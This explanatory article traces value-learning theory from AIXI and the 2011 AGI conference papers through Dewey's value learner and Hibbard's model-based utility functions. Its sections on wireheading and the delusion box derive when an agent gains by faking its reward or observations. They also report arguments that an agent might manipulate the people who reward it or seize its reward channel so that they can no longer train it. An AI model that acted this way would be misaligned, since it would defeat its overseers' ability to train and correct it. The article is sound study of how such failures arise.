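# Value learning from the 2011 AGI conference to reward modeling

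## Utility, reward and tampering in AI theory up to 2011

Value learning is the problem of building an AI system that learns from evidence what people want, so that its designers don't have to specify the goal in full. Companies that build chatbots now face this problem because they train their models on people's judgments of which answers are better. An early mathematical treatment came from theorists who studied ideal agents that no computer could run, and several of them presented their results at the AGI conference in August 2011.

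Google hosted the AGI-11 conference in Mountain View, California. Its announcement, *The Fourth Conference on Artificial General Intelligence*, presented the series as the only major one devoted wholly to AI with at least the breadth of human intelligence, at a time when most researchers worked on systems for one narrow task. Bill Hibbard, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin, later picked out three of the papers in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*. All three used the mathematics of rational agents to show how an agent could follow its equations perfectly and still fail the people who built it. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* dealt with agents that can rewrite their own program. Ring and Orseau's companion paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, dealt with agents that can rewrite what they observe. Dewey's *Learning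 what to value* (2011) proposed an agent that is uncertain about its utility function. Hibbard's reply, *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), which its journal received less than a month after the conference, defined utility on a learned model of the world.

### Agents, histories and utility

In this theory, an agent is anything that receives inputs and takes actions that affect its surroundings. A robot that waters a greenhouse is one example. At each time step it carries out an action, such as opening a valve, and receives an observation, such as a reading from a moisture sensor in the soil. The interaction history is the record of every action and observation so far, in order. A utility function assigns a number, here between 0 and 1, to each possible history, and the agent tries to make that number as high as it can.

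A reward is also a number, but it reaches the agent from outside, as one part of the observation. The greenhouse's owner might wire up the sensor so that the robot receives a reward of 1 when the soil is moist and 0 when it is dry. A reinforcement-learning agent's utility at each step is the reward it has just received, so the robot's utility function uses only that number, even though the owner cares about the soil.

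Actions have uncertain results, so the agent ranks them by expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the possible results, each multiplied by that result's probability. If opening one valve gives a utility of 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, its expected utility is 0.3, and a valve that gives 0.4 for certain is the better choice. When more than one step lies ahead, the agent averages over the possible next observations, assuming it will take the best action after each, and repeats this for every step up to its planning horizon. Many versions also discount, giving later utilities less weight.

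John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that any preferences that satisfy a few basic axioms can be represented by a utility function, which assigns a single number to each outcome. Hibbard concluded that the utility function expresses an agent's entire motivation. On this view, an agent that acquires computing power on the way to its goal does so because that scores well under its utility function, not because it has a second, hidden drive for computing power.

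### Bayes' rule and AIXI

To compute an expectation the agent needs a probability distribution, which is a list of possibilities with a probability for each, adding up to 1. Bayes' rule is the recipe for revising such a list when evidence comes in. For a hypothesis *q* and a history *h*:

$$P(q \mid h) = \frac{P(h \mid q)\,P(q)}{P(h)}$$

Here P(*q*) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence, and P(*h* | *q*) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Dividing by P(*h*) makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

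Hibbard describes a simple environment, a program that produces the observation 1 with probability 0.8 and the observation 0 with probability 0.2. It produces the sequence 1, 0, 1 with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128, while a program that tosses a fair coin produces the same sequence with probability 0.125. An agent that initially assigned 50% to each program would, after seeing this sequence, assign 0.128 / (0.128 + 0.125), or about 51%, to the biased one. After ten observations, eight of them 1s, it would assign 87%. The prior still matters, because an agent that started at four to one in favor of the fair coin would assign the biased program only 63% after the same ten observations.

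Marcus Hutter, then at the Swiss research institute IDSIA, built an ideal agent on this rule and called it AIXI ("AI" plus the Greek letter ξ, his symbol for the weighted mixture of environments). Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, started from the remark that designers rarely know in advance either the environment an agent will face or the right utility function for it. AIXI's way with the unknown environment is to consider every computable one. Each candidate is a program that takes in actions and puts out observations and rewards, and its starting weight halves with every extra bit of length, so simple worlds count for more. (The four-to-one prior above is what AIXI would use if the biased program were two bits longer than the fair one.)

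In words, AIXI discards every program that conflicts with the history so far. It then looks for the policy, meaning a rule that fixes an action for every possible history, that would collect the most future reward on average over the surviving programs, with the shorter ones weighing more. In a simplified form:

$$p^{*} = \arg\max_{p} \sum_{q} 2^{-\ell(q)}\, V(p,q)$$

The sum runs over the surviving programs *q*, and ℓ(*q*) is the length of *q* in bits. V(*p*, *q*) is the total future reward that policy *p* would earn if *q* were the real environment, and "arg max" picks the policy with the highest sum. AIXI takes the action that this policy prescribes, receives an observation and a reward, and repeats the calculation.

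Hutter's treatment of the unknown utility function is much less detailed. People supply the function bit by bit, through the reward. Hutter deliberately made this channel one-way, because people are meant to dictate to the agent what is good and what is wrong. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which still takes AIXI as its theoretical ideal, correctly describes the agent as highly uncertain at first about both the workings of its environment and the reward function. This uncertainty is about which actions bring reward. AIXI has no uncertainty about whether to pursue reward, because its formula adds up only rewards.

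Nobody can run AIXI, because it considers an endless list of programs and no general method can tell whether a given program will ever produce its next output. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, called AIXI "limit-computable", which means that an ordinary program can produce a series of provisional answers that eventually settles on the correct one. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that AIXI is not limit-computable by default. One obstacle is that it is hard to find out whether two actions are exactly equally good. An agent that only has to come within some small margin of the best expected reward is limit-computable, if one defines long-run value carefully. Cruder approximations existed by 2011, and one of them learned tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and Pacman without being given the rules.

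Ring and Orseau used incomputable agents, which cannot exist, on the grounds that only these are guaranteed to find the optimal strategy. If such an agent does something its designers would hate, the fault must lie in what they told it to maximize, not in its reasoning. A weaker, real machine may never find that strategy, however, and the theory does not predict when one will.

### Wireheading and the delusion box

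In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner described rats that could send current through a wire into their own brains. According to Hibbard's summary, the rats neglected to eat in order to keep activating it. The corresponding fault in machines is now called "wireheading". A wireheading agent raises its reward signal, or its evidence of success, by tampering with it, without doing what the signal was meant to indicate. The greenhouse robot would be wireheading if it pulled the moisture sensor out of the soil and dropped it in a bucket.

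Hutter wrote in 2003 that a sufficiently intelligent agent might manipulate or threaten the people who reward it, and that if there were no people to manipulate, AIXI might hack into its reward feedback directly. But he expected AIXI not to hack its feedback because doing so would be bad for its long-term survival, which he also gave as the reason most people avoid hard drugs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, took the opposite view. According to *Delusion Box*, an entry on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, Yudkowsky had argued before Ring and Orseau did that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, so that its users could no longer use it to train AIXI.

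Ring and Orseau gave the dispute a formal setting. They split the agent's surroundings into an inner environment, where the real events happen, and a "delusion box" that every observation passes through before reaching the agent. At each step the agent's action has two parts, an ordinary action on the inner environment and a small program for the box to run. The program initially leaves observations unchanged, but the agent can replace it with any other program, including one that turns every reward into a 1.

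Will it? A learning agent doesn't know at first that the box is there, so let P be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and let *r* be the average reward it expects from honest work if there is a box that it leaves alone. The maximum reward is 1. If the agent programs the box, it can expect at least P × 1, since it gets full reward whenever the box is real. If it ignores the box, it can expect at most P × *r* + (1 − P) × 1. This last term is generous, because it supposes that in a world without a box honest work would earn the maximum. Even so, tampering comes out ahead as soon as

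$$P > \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

The threshold is two-thirds for an honest reward of 0.5 and about 91% for 0.9. An agent that is doing well at its real task therefore needs more confidence before it tampers, but the threshold stays below certainty for any honest reward short of perfect, and exploration can bring P arbitrarily close to certainty. Ring and Orseau assume that this exploration has already taken place. They also call their results "statements" with "arguments" rather than theorems with proofs, though the algebra for the reinforcement-learning agent is short enough that the label seems to matter little.

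Ring and Orseau found a difference between drug use and tampering that weakens the case Hutter had made by comparing them. A human addict loses the capacity to reason, whereas a reward-seeking agent has to overwrite only the reward part of its observations. It still receives the rest, so it can watch for danger while collecting a constant reward of 1. They then made the agent mortal by letting the environment read and change its code. In a simplified case, the only alternative to the original program was one that always acted the same way and set its own input to 0. There, the optimal reward-seeker behaved exactly like an agent whose sole aim was to keep its code intact. Concern for survival, which Hutter had expected to hold the agent back from tampering, is therefore compatible with it. This case is narrow, and Ring and Orseau extended the result to reward-seekers in general by judgment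 rather than derivation.

Reward is not the only weak point. Ring and Orseau examined three other designs, which differ from the reward-seeker in their utility functions and, in two cases, in how they weigh the future:

| Agent | Source of its utility | Use of the delusion box |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show the goal reached | Feeds itself the shortest series of observations that counts as success |
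| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next input | Replaces its input with something predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many possible environments as it can | Avoids constant use, because the box hides the inner environment from it |

The goal-seeking agent has a goal instead of a reward, but it can still achieve that goal by tampering, because its designers defined the goal by what the agent would observe, and a faked observation satisfies the definition as well as a real one. To succeed this way, both this agent and the prediction-seeking agent have to stop observing their real environment. Ring and Orseau thought that these two resembled human drug users more closely than the reward-seeking agent did.

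Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent might be the best basis for general intelligence. The recommendation is odd, because the agent avoids the delusion box only by having the goal of finding things out, which doesn't help an owner who wants it to do something else, such as water tomatoes. Hibbard similarly objected that the agent's utility function is very specialized, and that designers need a way to protect agents with many different purposes from self-delusion. In his 2013 survey, *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, Yampolskiy still judged wireheading an unsolved problem for self-improving machines above a certain level of ability.

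### Inverse reinforcement learning

All of these agents come with a utility function that somebody has already chosen. A separate line of work in mainstream machine learning had studied how to infer one for more than a decade. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the problem, now called inverse reinforcement learning. The task is to find a reward function that would explain someone's observed behavior, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for behavior that earns a lot of reward. One motive, according to LessWrong's summary of Russell's case, was that people and animals have no reward function that anyone can read off directly. Another was that a machine that learns a task from demonstrations may do better if it first works out what the demonstrator is trying to achieve.

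Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the first algorithms in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They used Markov decision processes, a standard model in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action taken. In 2004, Abbeel and Ng applied the idea in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to tasks such as driving, where a person can demonstrate good performance but would struggle to write down how to weigh the different considerations. They assumed that the expert's reward was a weighted sum of known features, and used the demonstrations to learn how to perform the task.

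The main difficulty, clear from the start, was that many reward functions fit the same behavior, which Ng and Russell called degeneracy. A reward function that gives the same number to everything fits any behavior, because no action is worse than another. Less trivially, a gardener who waters the beds every dry morning may care about moist soil or about keeping to a routine, and watching the gardener through a dry summer would not distinguish the two. More data of the same sort does not help. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch credit Russell with noticing as early as 1998 that the reward function stays undetermined even when one knows the optimal behavior perfectly.

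Ng and Russell used a rule of thumb to choose among the reward functions that fit the observed behavior. They preferred one under which that behavior beats the alternatives by the widest margin, which linear programming, a standard optimization technique, can find efficiently. The output is a point estimate, a single best guess that does not indicate how many other reward functions would have fit the same behavior.

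## Dewey's agent that is uncertain about its utility function

Ng and Russell's algorithms produced a single best guess about what someone wants. Daniel Dewey asked how an agent should act while it still considers many answers possible. Dewey was affiliated with the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. His six-page paper starts from the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 prediction that a machine better than people at designing machines would design an even better one, which would do the same, and so on. After such an "intelligence explosion", how far people got what they valued would depend on the goals of the resulting machines, so Dewey wanted to know what goals a designer can actually give to a very capable agent.

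### The case against reward

In the standard theory, an agent is a mathematical function from histories to actions, and nothing in its surroundings can alter it. Dewey worked instead with an "agent implementation", a physical structure that computes such a function as long as nothing interferes with it. A delivery robot, for example, operates in the real world, which includes its own circuits, and these can be damaged or rewired. The distinction matters little for a chess program, which cannot alter its own hardware, but a very capable agent could predict what would happen to its hardware and choose its actions accordingly.

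In a simulation, a reinforcement learner's designers can write the rules so that only the intended task produces reward. In the real world they control only part of the environment, so they have to build and protect a physical link between the task and the reward. The agent does the task only to get reward, so it will wirehead whenever it expects more reward from wireheading than from the task. Dewey concluded that reinforcement learning in the real world can define only agents whose goal is to maximize expected reward, and that such agents would often work against people's goals.

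The argument applies to agents that plan by predicting their future rewards, as AIXI does. It doesn't show what a system will pursue if its designers use rewards only to train it.

### Three decision rules

Dewey's alternative came in two steps. An observation-utility maximizer calculates utility for itself, with a function that its designers built in, and does not wait for a number from outside. A value learner has a whole pool of such functions and a rule for judging, from the evidence, how likely each is to be the right one. In slightly simplified notation, the agents choose their next action as follows:

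$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Reward maximizer:}\quad & \arg\max_{a}\ \sum_{H} P(H \mid h,a)\,(r_k+\dots+r_m)\\
\text{Observation-utility maximizer:}\quad & \arg\max_{a}\ \sum_{H} P(H \mid h,a)\,U(H)\\
\text{Value learner:}\quad & \arg\max_{a}\ \sum_{H} P_1(H \mid h,a)\sum_{U\in\mathcal{U}} P_2(U \mid H)\,U(H)
\end{aligned}
$$

Here *h* is the history so far, and *a* is an action the agent could take now, at step *k*. *H* is a complete history that begins with *h* and *a* and runs to the agent's last step, *m*. P(*H* | *h*, *a*) is the probability that *H* will be the complete history if the agent takes *a*. Since *H* includes the agent's own later actions, the agent has to predict those too.

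The rules differ in how they score a complete history. The reward maximizer adds up the rewards *r* it would receive from now until the end. The observation-utility maximizer applies its one utility function, *U*. The value learner applies every function in its pool, 𝒰, and averages the results, weighting each function by P₂(*U* | *H*), the probability that *U* is the right one given everything in that history. P₁ has the same role as P in the other rules, and the subscripts only distinguish the agent's beliefs about what will happen (P₁) from its beliefs about which utility function is right (P₂).

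An observation-utility maximizer has no general reason to rewrite its utility function, because it would judge the results by its current one. But since that function takes only actions and observations as inputs, the agent can still feed itself fake evidence of success, as Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent did. The designers must also write the correct function before they switch the agent on, which Hutter had already said they could rarely do. The value learner removes that requirement.

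All three rules above stop at a fixed last step, and even the one with a single utility function took a long time to work out in full generality. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extended AIXI to a broad class of utility functions over endless histories. They proved that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that events in the very distant future matter very little. Some programs in AIXI's list stop producing observations partway through. Such a stop can be read as the agent's death or as ignorance about what comes next, and the choice affects the agent's behavior. In their example, one action safely gives a reward of 1 per step, while another gives 2 but carries a 50% risk of ending the interaction each time. If each step counts half as much as the one before, the safe policy is worth 1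 and the risky one two-thirds. An agent that rescaled its probabilities to ignore possible endings would value the risky policy at 2.

### A courier that can phone ahead

The value learner weights each utility function by its probability at the end of the predicted history, not its current probability. An example in *Value learners & wireheading*, a LessWrong post about Dewey's formalism, shows why. A courier robot has to bring a sandwich to its owner, who is equally likely, in the robot's estimate, to be at home or at work. The robot's pool contains two utility functions. *U*(home) gives 1 if the sandwich arrives at the owner's home and 0 otherwise, and *U*(work) does the same for the workplace. Suppose the robot can also phone first to ask where the owner is. The owner always answers truthfully, but the sandwich cools during the delay, so a correct delivery is worth only 0.9.

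If the robot goes straight to the owner's home, its expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. Finding out on arrival whether it guessed right doesn't change this. If it never finds out, it scores the delivery 0.5. If it does, half of the possible histories score 1 and half score 0, which also averages to 0.5.

Phoning leads to two possible histories, each with probability 0.5. In one, the owner answers "home" and the robot goes there. By the end, P₂ gives *U*(home) a probability of 1, so the history scores 0.9. The history in which the owner answers "work" also scores 0.9, so the plan scores 0.9 and the robot phones.

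An agent that used its present probabilities would do something silly:

| Plan | Weighted by final probabilities (Dewey's rule) | Weighted by present probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to one address | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Phone, then go where the owner is | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.9 | 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.45 |

If the robot judged deliveries by its present probabilities, it would rate delivery to either address as half right, whatever the owner had told it on the phone, so it would count the call as only a delay.

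Decision theorists call the gain from asking a question the "expected value of information". *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) defines it as the expected utility of the best choice after the answer, minus that of the best choice without it. Without counting the delay, the courier robot's gain is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, well above the 0.1 of utility it loses by calling. If the robot were already 95% sure that its owner was at home, the gain would be only 0.05 and it should set off at once. In this example, the robot should phone whenever the utility lost by calling is smaller than its chance of guessing wrong.

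*A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* proves, in a lemma, that perfect information never lowers expected utility if getting it uses up nothing the agent values, since the agent can always ignore it. But information can be useless. Suppose the robot is 95% sure that its owner is at home, and a neighbor who is right 80% of the time says the owner is at work. By Bayes' rule, the robot should still be about 83% sure that the owner is at home. It would go to the home whatever the neighbor said, so the answer is of no use to it. The value learner therefore asks questions only when an answer might change what it does, and nobody has to program it separately to be curious about its owner's wishes.

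### When the uncertainty makes no difference

The courier's uncertainty is really about where a person is, and one could have given it the single goal of bringing the sandwich to its owner. The LessWrong post concedes that value learning is needlessly indirect here. The same substitution works for every value learner. The inner sum in Dewey's rule takes a complete history and returns a number, so it is itself a utility function:

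$$\tilde U(H)=\sum_{U\in\mathcal{U}}P_2(U\mid H)\,U(H)$$

Substituting this function for *U* turns the observation-utility maximizer's rule into the value learner's rule. As *Value learners & wireheading* puts it, trying to change utility functions on the basis of the history "just gives you back a utility function". The agent changes the probability it assigns to each function in the pool as it learns, but the combined function is fixed once the designers choose 𝒰 and P₂. The designers still need to know in advance what would count as evidence for the right utility function, though they no longer need to know the function itself.

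Now suppose that no more evidence about the utility function will arrive. The probability of each function is then a constant, *w*, which is the same in every history that the agent can still bring about:

$$\tilde U(H)=\sum_{U\in\mathcal{U}}w_U\,U(H)=\bar U(H)$$

The result is a weighted average of the functions in the pool. An agent that gives two functions 50% each will choose the same actions as an agent that is certain their average is correct. Without its phone, the courier acts as if it had the fixed goal of earning 0.5 at either address.

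Ramachandran and Amir had proved a version of this for Markov decision processes in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). They showed that, given a probability distribution over reward functions, the policy with the lowest expected loss is the optimal policy for the mean reward function. The proof uses the fact that a policy's value is linear in the reward function. The value is a sum of the states' rewards, each weighted by how often and how soon the policy reaches that state. For a fixed policy, these weights don't depend on the reward function, so one can average the rewards first and plan afterwards.

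Having a distribution over utility functions therefore doesn't by itself make an agent cautious or deferential. In the online discussion *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, Michael Cohen suggested that people who base a safety idea on uncertainty about utility should think instead about expected information gain, which typically shrinks fast as the agent acts. Rohin Shah replied that he spoke of uncertainty because that is the actual change to the code, but agreed that uncertainty matters only while the agent has something left to learn.

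An agent that, unlike Dewey's, isn't risk-neutral is an exception. Suppose the courier can't phone but can leave the sandwich in a locker between the two addresses, and that doing so is worth 0.45 under both functions. The average function favors guessing an address, which is worth 0.5 on average. An agent that compares plans by their worst case would choose the locker, but it has to know the separate functions to make that comparison.

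Averaging also requires a common scale. Boutilier (2003) pointed out that decisions made by averaging over utility functions are sensitive to how each function is represented. Suppose the courier robot gives "home" a probability of 60%, and success counts as 1 under either function. Going home is then worth 0.6 and going to work is worth 0.4. If the designers had counted success as 0.5 in *U*(home), that function would still rank outcomes in the same order, but going home would be worth only 0.3 and the robot would go to work. The correct scale looks obvious when the choice is between two locations, but it is far less obvious when one function in the pool values people's freedom and another values their safety.

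### What Dewey left open

According to Dewey, a value learner can come to pursue any utility function, even one that nobody knows at the start, if its designers specify what counts as evidence for it. Specifying that evidence is most of the difficulty. The formula doesn't define the pool or P₂, and a value learner with a bad P₂ will pursue the wrong thing just as capably as an observation-utility maximizer with a bad *U*. If the right function isn't in the pool, no amount of evidence will lead the agent to it.

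Researchers had already provided these missing parts for narrower problems. *Utilities as Random Variables* (2000) took the prior from a database of utility functions supplied by other people, and looked for structure in them that would make it easier to question the next person. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2005) used yes-or-no questions about whether an outcome is worth more than a given amount. Both papers deal with people who can answer questions about a known list of outcomes, which is much easier than working out what humanity would want from a machine that can do almost anything.

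Ramachandran and Amir showed how to get P₂ from behavior. They assumed that an expert is trying to maximize some reward function *R*, and does so by a fixed policy. The better an action is under *R*, the more likely the expert is to take it:

$$P(\text{action } a \text{ in state } s \mid R)\ \propto\ e^{\alpha\,Q^{*}(s,a,R)}$$

Here *Q*\* is the total future reward that the expert could earn under *R* after taking that action, and α measures how much the observer trusts the expert to choose well. Bayes' rule then turns a prior over reward functions and a record of the expert's actions into a posterior. They suggested different priors for different problems, such as one under which most states have a reward near zero. In tests on randomly generated problems with 10 to 1,000 states, their method recovered the expert's rewards much more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm. They also showed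 that when the observer knows the expert's whole policy and the policy is optimal, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward function under one particular prior.

The result depends heavily on α. Suppose a courier thinks its owner is equally likely to value either speed or careful handling, and then watches the owner carry a cake slowly. Let the careful action be worth 1 if the owner values care and 0 if the owner values speed, and let the fast action be worth the reverse. With α = 2, the probability that the owner values care rises from 50% to 88%. With α = 0.5, it rises to only 62%. Watching the owner carry the cake doesn't show which α is correct. Dewey's formula doesn't specify how competent people are at pursuing what they want, so somebody has to decide that.

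The other large gap is computation. The value learner has to consider every complete history to the end of its life, and the obvious shortcut of looking only a fixed number of steps ahead can make the agent want to change itself. An agent that looks ten steps ahead cares at step 1 about events up to step 11. At step 2 it will also care about step 12, and may give up something at step 11 for it. At step 1 the agent counts that as a loss, so it has a reason to modify itself to look only nine steps ahead next time, then eight. Because of this, *Value learners & wireheading* complains that value learners have attractive properties but do not work well with approximation.

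Dewey noted in a footnote that a value learner with coherent probabilities cannot purposely shift its own beliefs about which utility function is right.

### The objections of 2011

Dewey circulated a longer draft in the spring of 2011, and readers argued over whether its categories meant anything. The draft contained a proof that every agent is an observation-utility maximizer. The proof defines, for any agent, a utility function that gives 1 to a history in which each action is the one the agent would take, and 0 to all others. The agent maximizes this function perfectly, so a robot that drives in circles is maximizing a utility function for driving in circles.

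The proof is correct, but critics were right that such a function can neither guide a designer nor predict anything, because one has to know what the agent will do before writing the function down. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) had already distinguished the utility function from the agent's internals. It treats the function as a statement of the problem the designer wants solved, and an agent can do well by it without representing it anywhere. Dewey's value learner is a design. The designer first writes down the pool of possible utility functions and the rule for evidence, then derives the behavior from them, so the trivial construction doesn't threaten it. The construction does mean that finding a description under which a machine looks like a value learner isn't enough to show that it is one.

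Such a description can be tested empirically. *Agents and Devices* (2018) uses Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to compute the probability that something is acting to maximize any reward function at all. For a value learner, one could also change the evidence about what its owner wants. If the owner says "work" instead of "home", the courier should go somewhere else, while a robot that drives in circles will keep circling.

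Hibbard raised a related objection, that one can turn any observation-utility maximizer into a reward maximizer that behaves identically. The reward is zero at every step except the last, when it equals the utility of the whole history. Dewey replied that in reinforcement learning the reward is part of what the agent observes, so it has to come from the environment, and nobody can define it to equal a formula. Hibbard's algebra holds as long as the reward equals the utility. But something can alter a real reward signal, and the two agents then have different incentives.

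The programmer Curt Welch objected on engineering grounds in an April 2011 online thread about Dewey's draft. He argued that any machine that follows the formula must contain hardware that calculates the expected value, and that it can be seen as two machines, one producing a number and the other choosing actions to make that number large. A sufficiently intelligent agent could modify the first machine, because it is a physical object. Welch concluded that every such agent is still a reward maximizer, with the same incentive to wirehead.

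Suppose the courier considers staying where it is and rewiring its calculator to output 1 forever. A planner that predicts the calculator's future output gives this plan a 1, which is higher than the 0.9 for phoning and delivering. A planner that applies the present calculator to the predicted history, in which the courier rewired itself and delivered nothing, gives it a 0. Both planners need the same hardware, so Welch's premise is true, but his conclusion does not follow from it. Dewey's rules describe the second planner.

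Welch's point about hardware still partly holds. The formula can't guarantee that engineers will manage to build the planner it describes, and Dewey's own definition guarantees correct behavior only from an unaltered implementation. Tim Tyler, who had started the thread and admired the paper, took a middle position. He thought such systems were likely to wirehead unless their designers took special care, but that putting the evaluation inside the agent helps, because the designers can then build in the goal directly instead of having the agent infer it from a reward signal. Dewey acknowledged that the draft's account of wireheading had failed to convince people.

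### Four separable ideas

The value learner combines several ideas that a designer could adopt one at a time:

- **The goal is learned.** The designers supply a way to find out what is worth pursuing, and the agent works out the rest from evidence.
- **The goal is a distribution.** The agent keeps track of how probable each utility function is and doesn't settle on one.
- **Evidence is separate from the goal.** The owner's answer on the phone tells the courier what to want, but hearing a particular answer is not what it wants. For a reward maximizer, the signal from its owner is the thing to maximize.
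- **Learning continues during action.** The agent expects to find out more about its goal and takes this into account when it plans, which is why the courier phones.

Earlier designs had some of these without the others:

| Design | Learns the goal | Keeps a distribution over goals | Separates evidence from goal | Goes on learning the goal while acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | No, it always pursues reward | No | No | No, it learns only how to get reward |
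| Ng and Russell's algorithms | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ramachandran and Amir's method | Yes | Yes, until it plans | Yes | No |
| Dewey's value learner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The distribution and the continued learning depend on each other more than the list suggests. Ramachandran and Amir computed a distribution over reward functions, but their machine had finished observing the expert before it had to act, so they could replace the whole distribution with its mean and lose nothing.

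## Hibbard's utility functions defined on a learned model of the world

Dewey moved the calculation of utility inside the agent, but an agent that judges success by its observations can still fake those observations. Hibbard's agent uses its observations only to work out what the world is like, and then assigns a utility to the state of the world.

Hibbard took the idea from his own feelings about his dogs. He couldn't see them but was confident that they were in the kitchen, and he believed they were resting because he couldn't hear them. He used this mental picture of the house to judge that they were reasonably happy. A film on television would show him events that never happened, but he would know that they were make-believe and would not change his beliefs about the real world. Someone who cares about the dogs themselves has a reason to avoid anything that would make this mental picture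 wrong.

### From observations to a model, and from the model to utility

The agent first infers a model of its environment. AIXI keeps every program that fits its history, but Hibbard's agent keeps only the most probable one:

$$q_0=\arg\max_{q}\ P(h\mid q)\,P(q)$$

As before, *h* is the history of actions and observations, and the prior P(*q*) is higher for shorter programs. The program can make random choices and have internal states that the agent never observes directly, such as soil moisture.

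The agent then computes utility from those hidden states. It can't be sure what they are, so it weights each possibility by its probability:

$$u(h)=\sum_{z}P(z\mid h,q_0)\;u_{q_0}(h,z)$$

Here *z* is one possible sequence of hidden states, and *u* with the subscript *q*₀ is the utility the agent would assign if it knew *z* had occurred.

Suppose the greenhouse robot gets a utility of 1 for watering dry soil or leaving moist soil alone, and 0 otherwise. If its sensor readings make dry soil 90% likely, watering has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Now suppose the robot has dropped the sensor in a bucket. Its history includes that action, so in its model the readings describe the bucket. If the estimated probability of dry soil falls back to 50%, watering and not watering each have an expected utility of only 0.5.

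The utility depends on the agent's actions as well as its observations. Two histories can contain identical sensor readings even though the sensor is in the soil in one and in the bucket in the other. A utility function that uses only observations must assign both histories the same value. Ring and Orseau's result about the delusion box concerned such functions, so Hibbard's agent doesn't contradict it. Formally, the agent is a special case of Dewey's observation-utility maximizer, because *u*(*h*) is still a function of the history. It is protected because it computes that function using a model that includes its own tampering.

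### Why the agent keeps looking

Hibbard tested the idea on two small worlds made of true-or-false variables. In one, the agent sees two variables and has to match a third, which it can infer from the others. The variables follow a repeating pattern, but at every step there is a 1% chance that one of them breaks it, so old observations gradually become unreliable. The agent can overwrite what it sees but doesn't, because it would then lose track of the third variable.

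In the other example, a variable *s* is set randomly to true or false, with equal probability, every four steps and keeps its value in between. The agent must guess the value of *s* at the next step, and gets a utility of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. It can observe *s* or use a switch to replace the reading with any value it chooses. The agent learns the four-step cycle before it has to earn utility.

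| Step in the cycle | What happens to *s* | Expected utility if the agent observes | Expected utility if it always fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes a new random value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Stays the same | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Stays the same | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | Stays the same | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | | 0.875 | 0.5 |

Nobody can predict the new value, so even an honest observer is right only half the time at step 1. After that it knows the answer for three steps. An agent that always fakes its readings never finds out what the new value was, and has to guess every time. It could show itself any reading it liked, but its utility depends on *s*. (Hibbard's figure of 0.875 assumes that the agent sees the current value before it guesses the next one. In his general framework each action comes before that step's observation, so the agent would have to predict two steps ahead and would average 0.75,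 which is still well above 0.5.)

The agent in the table needs to observe *s* only once per cycle, just after it changes. It could fake the other three readings without losing any utility, so it has no general incentive to keep its observations accurate.

Hibbard's general explanation is that such agents must "sharpen the probabilities" of hidden states in order to maximize utility. This holds in his examples because the agent is trying to match its action to a hidden state. Sharper probabilities don't raise expected utility by themselves, because an observation is valuable only if it can change what the agent does, as with the courier's phone call.

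Hibbard notes that the reasoning fails in a deterministic world, where nothing happens at random. Once the agent has an accurate model of such a world, it can calculate every later state, so its utility function gives it no reason to keep observing. Fake readings don't benefit it either, since they don't change the states that count. But it might stop checking a model that is subtly wrong. Keeping only the single most probable program makes this worse, because an agent that still considered several programs would value an observation that could tell them apart. Hibbard proposes a separate training goal, so that the agent at first acts only to learn a good model and then switches to its real utility function. In many real settings, it should keep alternating between the two.

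### What the designers still have to specify

Designers have to write the utility function before the agent has learned the model that the function refers to. This is easy for chess, because they can program the whole model in advance, and it would be impossible if they knew nothing about the world. Hibbard places the physical world between these two cases. Designers know that it contains people, buildings and crops, so they can describe these with text, pictures or sounds, and the agent can look for matching structures in its learned model. In one of his examples, the utility function equals 1 when a man named John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise.

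The description may match nothing in the model, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching. It may also match more than one thing. The greenhouse robot's model will contain both the soil's moisture and the sensor's reading. If the description is a set of pictures of damp soil, each taken while the sensor read "wet", it fits either one. If the robot attaches its goal to the reading, it will wirehead even though its model of the world is perfect. Hibbard assumes that the agent comes with an algorithm for matching descriptions to the model.

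Hibbard also acknowledges in the paper that he relies on two examples and has no proof covering a broad class of agents. He makes a stronger claim in the list of writings on his website, *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, which says that the paper "solves the 'wireheading' problem". His approach also requires an accurate model. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, accepted this, but argued that an agent with a bad model would fail in much simpler ways first. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer can come to harm without a delusion box.

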